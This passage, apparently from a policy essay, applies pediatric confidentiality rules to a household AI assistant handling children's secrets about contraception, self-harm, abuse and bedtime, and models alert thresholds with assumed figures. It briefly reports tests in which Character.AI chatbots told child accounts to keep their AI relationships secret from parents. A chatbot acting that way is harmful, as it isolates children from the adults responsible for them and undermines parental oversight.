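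A company can still choose not to encourage children to confide in its assistant. The assistant can respond to the boy who isn't eating, find out whether he is in danger and help him reach a person, without asking about his feelings every night or presenting itself as his friend. It would still fulfill the few duties a child most needs, and the company would have much less information to leak, misjudge or sell. This would disappoint some teenagers, including the girl in Wen's study who wanted something to talk to every day. But few of the protections have been tested, so her disappointment is probably less harmful than encouraging millions of children to rely on them.

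## What should an assistant do in the hard cases?

Even an assistant that doesn't encourage children to confide in it will sometimes hear their secrets, and parents will ask about them. The rules it borrows from pediatrics can then conflict, because it may have to keep Beth's confidence, protect her from harm and be honest with Karen at the same time.

Asking the same questions in the same order each time would help. The order proposed below draws on clinicians' rules and on the evidence about portals, alerts and language models, but nobody has tested it in families.

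1. Who is speaking, and what authority does that person have?
2. What has the assistant told each family member about privacy?
3. How serious is the possible harm, and how likely is it?
4. What is the least intrusive step that would deal with it?
5. Who outside the family can help?

An assistant should first check who is asking, because even a correct answer is a leak if it goes to the wrong person. Britain's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, tells doctors in *Protecting children and young people* that if they don't recognize someone who phones for information, they should confirm who it is, perhaps by calling back, and find out why the person wants it. An assistant could send its answer to Karen's own phone instead of reading it aloud in the kitchen. If it can't tell who is asking, it should say only what anyone in the house may hear.

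Asking the second question protects what Beth wrote when she believed it was private. Her parents can change the terms for future conversations if she hears about the change first, but the new terms shouldn't let them read conversations she had before the change.

The GMC's *0–18 years* allows a doctor to disclose a secret without consent if the likely benefits outweigh both the young person's interest in privacy and society's interest in trusting doctors. The doctor should disclose it if that is necessary to protect someone from death or serious harm. Disclosure can also cause harm, which counts against it.

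An assistant will often have to ask questions before it can judge a hard case. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people, and showed them chatbots' answers to fictional children in trouble. Most of them wanted the chatbot to find out more before giving advice.

The order has two exceptions. If someone could die within minutes, the assistant should urge the user to call emergency services before it tries to work out who is typing. If a parent is the danger, help from outside the family comes first.

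The GMC also tells doctors to record their reasons, whether or not they disclose information. A company could likewise record why it sent or withheld each alert, so that it could study its mistakes. It would have to store those records where no one could open them from a family account.

### A father asks about contraception

Beth asks the assistant how the pill works and whether a clinic would tell her parents. The next day, Paul asks the assistant from his own phone whether she has been asking about birth control.

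A British doctor normally wouldn't tell Paul. *Confidentiality children and young people*, from MDDUS, an organization that advises doctors on legal problems, says parents may see a child's records if the child agrees, or if she can't make the decision herself and access isn't against her interests. But it says doctors shouldn't normally disclose what she told them in confidence without her consent. The GMC lets doctors give contraceptive advice to someone under 16 without her parents' knowledge, on much the same conditions that Lord Fraser set in the Gillick case. In the United States, the answer would depend on the state. In either country, the doctor could ask Paul what has worried him, and could discuss whatever isn't confidential, which the AAP's *Preserving confidentiality* suggests doing with a parent at the end of a visit.

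The assistant can tell Paul that it doesn't repeat Beth's private conversations except in cases of serious danger, and that it can help him talk to her. It has to give this answer every time, even if Beth has only asked about French verbs. If it talked freely about her homework but refused to answer when he mentioned birth control, he would infer that she had asked about it.

With Beth, the assistant can explain how contraceptives work and where to get them. The answer to her question about the clinic depends on her age and state. One practitioner in Cha's study suggested answering such questions by giving the rule for each age and letting the child find the one that applies to her, which avoids collecting personal details. The assistant can also suggest involving a parent. According to the AAP, many teenagers will want to, but others may not feel safe or comfortable doing so.

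It should also ask whether anyone is pressuring her and whether her partner is much older. The GMC expects doctors to share information, usually with the police or social services, about sexual activity that involves force, pressure or a big difference in age or power. Chatbots can miss these signs. When one of Cha's invented children, a 14-year-old, asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, one chatbot answered without addressing the age gap. The assistant doesn't need the partner's name at this point, and the GMC warns that asking for it can lose a young person's trust.

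Paul could fairly object that a company should not keep this from him, especially in Idaho, where Beth's doctor would have to show him her notes if he asked. Some companies have given parents reason to be angry. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026) cites 50 hours of tests in which Character.AI's chatbots routinely told child accounts to keep their AI relationships secret from their parents. No assistant should ask a child to keep secrets from her parents, but declining to repeat Beth's question is different because she remains free to tell her father.

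Paul has a stronger complaint if nobody consulted him about the terms. He and Karen could reasonably have the assistant refer Beth to a doctor when she asks about sex, as long as she knows about the rule. But some teenagers who ask a chatbot will never ask a doctor. The GMC says worry about confidentiality is the biggest deterrent to young people seeking sexual health advice.

Beth's age makes the case harder for an assistant than for a doctor, who can judge the maturity of a patient under 16, as the GMC expects in *Making decisions*. An assistant should base its privacy rule for Beth on her age and the terms her family has been told, rather than on how mature she sounds.

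### An eight-year-old wants to stay up

At half past eight, Owen asks the tablet how to make it look switched off so that Karen won't notice he is still playing.

A pediatrician would support Karen's bedtime, which is clearly a parent's decision. She would also ask Owen why he doesn't want to sleep. He may just like the game, but he may also be afraid of the dark or kept awake by an argument downstairs.

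The assistant can do the same. It shouldn't help Owen trick his mother, but it can help him ask her for ten more minutes. Parents and experts in the study by Yu and colleagues disliked flat refusals, which they thought would frustrate young people or make them more curious. They preferred that a chatbot steer the conversation elsewhere. With Owen, the assistant could tell a short story in which everyone falls asleep.

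The assistant doesn't need to tell Karen about one attempt. She will soon find out that her son is awake, and if the assistant reports every naughty question, Owen will learn to ask elsewhere. If he is on the tablet at two in the morning for several nights, the assistant should tell her, because he is losing sleep and she may not know. A setting that turns the tablet off at bedtime would avoid most of this.

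Karen might reply that an eight-year-old should have no secrets from his mother, and that if the assistant knows he is awake and doesn't tell her, it has taken his side. This is persuasive, because most of the reasons for keeping a teenager's secrets barely apply to a child of eight. If Karen wants to hear about every attempt, she should be able to turn on those reports, and the assistant should tell Owen that she has.

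Imposing the same rule on older children would be a mistake. A bill in Congress, the CHATBOT Act, would make companies alert parents when a teenager tries to bypass parental controls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the bill would effectively require the same monitoring system for users of very different ages, although families expect different things of an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old.

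### A fifteen-year-old says she is hurting herself

Late one evening, Beth writes that she has been cutting herself. She begs the assistant not to tell anyone.

A clinician would ask Beth whether she is injured now, whether she wants to die and whether she has a plan. The GMC lists self-harm as a possible reason to disclose without consent when it puts a young person at risk of serious harm. If the clinician decided that Karen had to know, she would normally tell Beth before speaking to Karen. She might wait to tell Karen if the injuries were minor, Beth wasn't suicidal and they had another appointment that week.

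An assistant can't see the injuries or be sure that Beth will come back, so it has less reason to wait. It should ask whether she is badly hurt and whether she is thinking of ending her life. It should also give her a crisis line and be honest about alerts. If she is in immediate danger, it should urge her to call emergency services, and the company should alert Karen at once. Otherwise, the assistant could help Beth find the words to tell her mother, and the company could give her until the next day to do so before it sends an alert, though one day is a guess at a fair limit.

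Before the company alerts anyone, the assistant should ask the child what would happen at home if a parent knew. Amara, one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's fictional teenagers, lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. For a real girl in her position, alerting her father could be more dangerous than sending no alert, so a trained reviewer would have to find another adult or call the authorities.

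The alert should tell Karen when the conversation took place and how urgent it seems. Some participants in Yu's study also wanted it to include how often the subject had come up. Karen doesn't need the rest of the chat. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI commits to sharing only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. Its help page sensibly advises parents to spend the next few minutes asking about immediate safety, listening without judgment and helping the teenager reach someone she trusts.

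Beth may never confide in the assistant again, and teenagers who have never met her may stop trusting it too. *Shhh please don't tell*, an article on mental health care for young people, raises this problem for clinics. Telling a parent may make one patient safer, but if young people lose faith in confidentiality, others may hide important things or stay away. That is a good reason to keep alerts rare, but the assistant should still send one when a girl could die.

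Beth could also switch to a chatbot that doesn't alert parents. Fewer of the largest companies offer one since Meta announced parental alerts for suicide risk in July (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide risk*, 2026), but there are many smaller companies to choose from.

### A parent orders secret monitoring or a lie

Karen suspects that Beth has a boyfriend. She tells the assistant to send her everything Beth writes about boys and, if Beth asks, to say that nobody else can see her chats.

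A pediatrician should refuse to do either. She would ask what Karen is afraid of, because Karen may have seen something alarming, and would offer to raise it with Beth.

The assistant should refuse too, but still help Karen. It can show her the controls that Beth also knows about, explain the warning signs of an abusive relationship and help her plan a conversation. It has no reason to tell Beth that her mother asked, since Karen is a principal as well and her late-night worries deserve some privacy. But if Beth asks whether her parents can read her chats, the assistant must answer truthfully.

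Several experts in Yu's study thought close monitoring would backfire. One predicted that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents. Secret monitoring wouldn't put Beth off until she found out about it, but she would then have reason to doubt everything else the assistant had told her, including what it said about getting help.

Karen's request is hardest to refuse if she has found messages to Beth from a man of 40. Once Beth knows that her mother is watching, she may warn him or move to another app, and Karen will lose the evidence. But Karen can save the messages, take the phone and call the police, who can investigate without telling Beth. The assistant can help her do all this tonight. It can't check her story, and a controlling parent could tell the same one. A rule against secret monitoring will still leave some families without evidence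 they needed.

Owen, who is eight, asks whether Santa Claus is real, and his father, Paul, has told the assistant to say yes. The assistant can instead talk about what Santa does in the stories and suggest that Owen ask his dad. This follows the clinicians' compromise of neither volunteering the truth nor denying it. Many parents will find this priggish, and a sharp child may notice the dodge. But an exception for harmless lies would require the assistant to decide which lies are harmless, and a father who is hiding a grandmother's cancer probably thinks his lie is harmless too.

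### A child says the account holder hurts him

Owen tells the tablet that Karen hits him with a belt when Paul is out.

A clinician who suspected abuse would report it rather than call Karen to check. American clinicians must report suspected abuse, and the GMC expects British doctors to tell an agency such as children's services promptly, even if they aren't certain. Doctors shouldn't ask for consent or tell the family if that would put the child at greater risk. A report that turns out to be wrong is still justified if the doctor's concern was honest and reasonable and she gave only relevant information to the right agency. If the agency doesn't act and the child is still at risk, she should take her concern to the next level of authority.

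The assistant must first avoid making things worse. The company has to design it so that this conversation doesn't trigger a message to Karen or appear in any history she can open. Deleting the conversation might destroy evidence, so the company should keep a copy that no family account can access.

The assistant can then ask Owen whether he is hurt now and whom he feels safe with. It should leave questions about the details to trained investigators. It can help him reach a teacher, a grandparent or a children's helpline, or emergency services if he needs them tonight.

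Cha and colleagues found several ways a well-meant answer could go wrong. Practitioners said that young children would stop reading after the first paragraph. A child might back away if the chatbot called what happened "abuse." Telling him that school staff must report abuse could frighten him out of talking to them, but leaving this out would conflict with the rule about stating the limits of privacy in advance. The assistant could say, truthfully and less frighteningly, that his teacher may need to tell other people whose job is to keep children safe.

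The practitioners also criticized chatbots for assuming that a parent is safe to talk to, though they didn't always agree. When a chatbot sent one fictional child to her mother, one practitioner thought it could be very dangerous and another approved. So the assistant shouldn't simply send Owen to Paul.

The hardest question is whether the company should report Karen itself. If it used the doctor's standard across millions of homes, it could overwhelm the agencies and send investigators to many innocent families, because a sentence on a shared tablet may come from a cartoon or a visiting cousin. A trained person should review the conversation and report it when a child describes specific, serious harm that seems to be continuing. This would miss some children who only hint at harm.

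If Beth were the one reporting abuse, ChatGPT might have no safe adult to alert, because it links a teenager to only one parent and that parent could be the one hurting her. OpenAI lets adults name a "Trusted Contact," whom it may notify about a serious suicide concern, but teenagers can't use this feature. A version for them could let Beth name an aunt. OpenAI would have to check who the aunt was, because an adult who was exploiting a teenager would want to be her contact.

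### Separated parents give opposite instructions

Suppose Karen and Paul separate and share legal custody. Karen wants the assistant to stop talking to Beth at 9 p.m., but Paul allows it to continue until 11. Paul also asks the assistant to book a counselor for Beth, which Karen forbids.

A clinician would check the custody order and normally hold off on a disputed treatment that could wait. She would also avoid carrying messages between the parents.

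An assistant can follow each household's everyday rules, stopping at nine at Karen's and at eleven at Paul's. It can give both parents the same information about counseling, but it shouldn't book any until they agree, unless the law lets Beth consent alone or the court order lets one parent decide. It should keep each parent's private messages from the other. It should alert both parents to danger, unless a court order or a history of violence means one of them shouldn't be told. If a parent says a court order settles the matter, a person at the company should read it, since a model could misread it or accept a forgery.

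ChatGPT can't work this way while it allows only one linked parent. If Karen had set Quiet Hours from nine, Beth could choose which parent's rules applied by unlinking from Karen and linking to Paul.

Waiting for parents to agree favors one of them, as clinicians know from disputes over intensive care. Here it lets Karen block Beth's counseling, and a court could take months to overrule her. A deadline wouldn't help much, because the assistant has no authority to decide between the parents when it passes. The assistant can tell Beth about help that may not need both parents' agreement, such as her school counselor, and it can tell Karen and Paul that the delay may be hurting her. If Beth becomes seriously unwell, the assistant should treat the situation as a danger to her rather than a dispute between her parents.

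### How easily should an alert go off?

Several of these cases depend on how much evidence of danger a company needs before it alerts a parent. Suppose 10,000 teenagers use an assistant and 100 of them are in serious danger. A broad alert, triggered by almost any dark remark, catches 80% of those in danger and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. A narrow alert, triggered only by an explicit statement, catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.2%. All these figures are assumptions.

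| | Broad alert | Narrow alert |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers in danger it catches | 80 | 50 |
| Teenagers in danger it misses | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 198 | About 20 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 29% | 71% |

The broad alert finds 30 more teenagers in danger and causes about 178 more false alarms, or roughly six for each extra teenager. Many parents would accept six awkward conversations to find one more teenager in danger. OpenAI has similarly said it would rather sometimes raise a false alarm than stay silent.

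But the figures in the table hold only if teenagers keep confiding in the assistant. If the broad alert makes a share *s* of those in danger stop, it catches only 80 × (1 − *s*) teenagers in danger, which equals the narrow alert's 50 when *s* is 37.5%. Above that share, the broad alert catches fewer of them than the narrow one and still produces far more false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the narrow alert makes nobody stop talking, and that those who do stop would have been as easy to detect as the rest. If the narrow alert made 10% stop talking, it would catch 45, and the broad alert's break-even point would rise to about 44%.

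The broad alert could be a bad choice even below the break-even point. If it silenced 20%, it would catch 64 teenagers, 14 more than the narrow alert. But the 20 in danger who stopped confiding in the assistant couldn't get a crisis line from it or be urged to talk to someone. With the narrow alert, all 100 would still be talking to it, including the 50 whose parents weren't alerted.

Nobody has measured how many teenagers in danger would stop talking to an assistant because of alerts, and the evidence about doctors and clinics doesn't settle the question. In Ford's trial, students who weren't promised confidentiality were 16% less likely than the others to be willing to discuss sensitive subjects. A drop of that size would leave the broad alert with about 67 catches. In the Wisconsin survey, 59% of girls said they would stop or delay using services, and a drop of that size would leave it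 with 33. These figures fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, and neither comes from teenagers in danger or from conversations with an AI.

Some teenagers might keep talking to an assistant but stop telling it the truth. ACT for Youth's *Who Needs to Know?* cites research showing that adolescents may lie when a clinician asks sensitive questions in front of a parent. If they also lied to an assistant, the company's software would classify them as safe.

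The other numbers are uncertain too. The figure of 100 teenagers in danger is a guess, and no company has published what share of teenagers in danger its alerts catch or how often the alerts are false alarms. Nobody has measured what parents do after an alert, so a father who responds by punishing his daughter counts as a success in the table.
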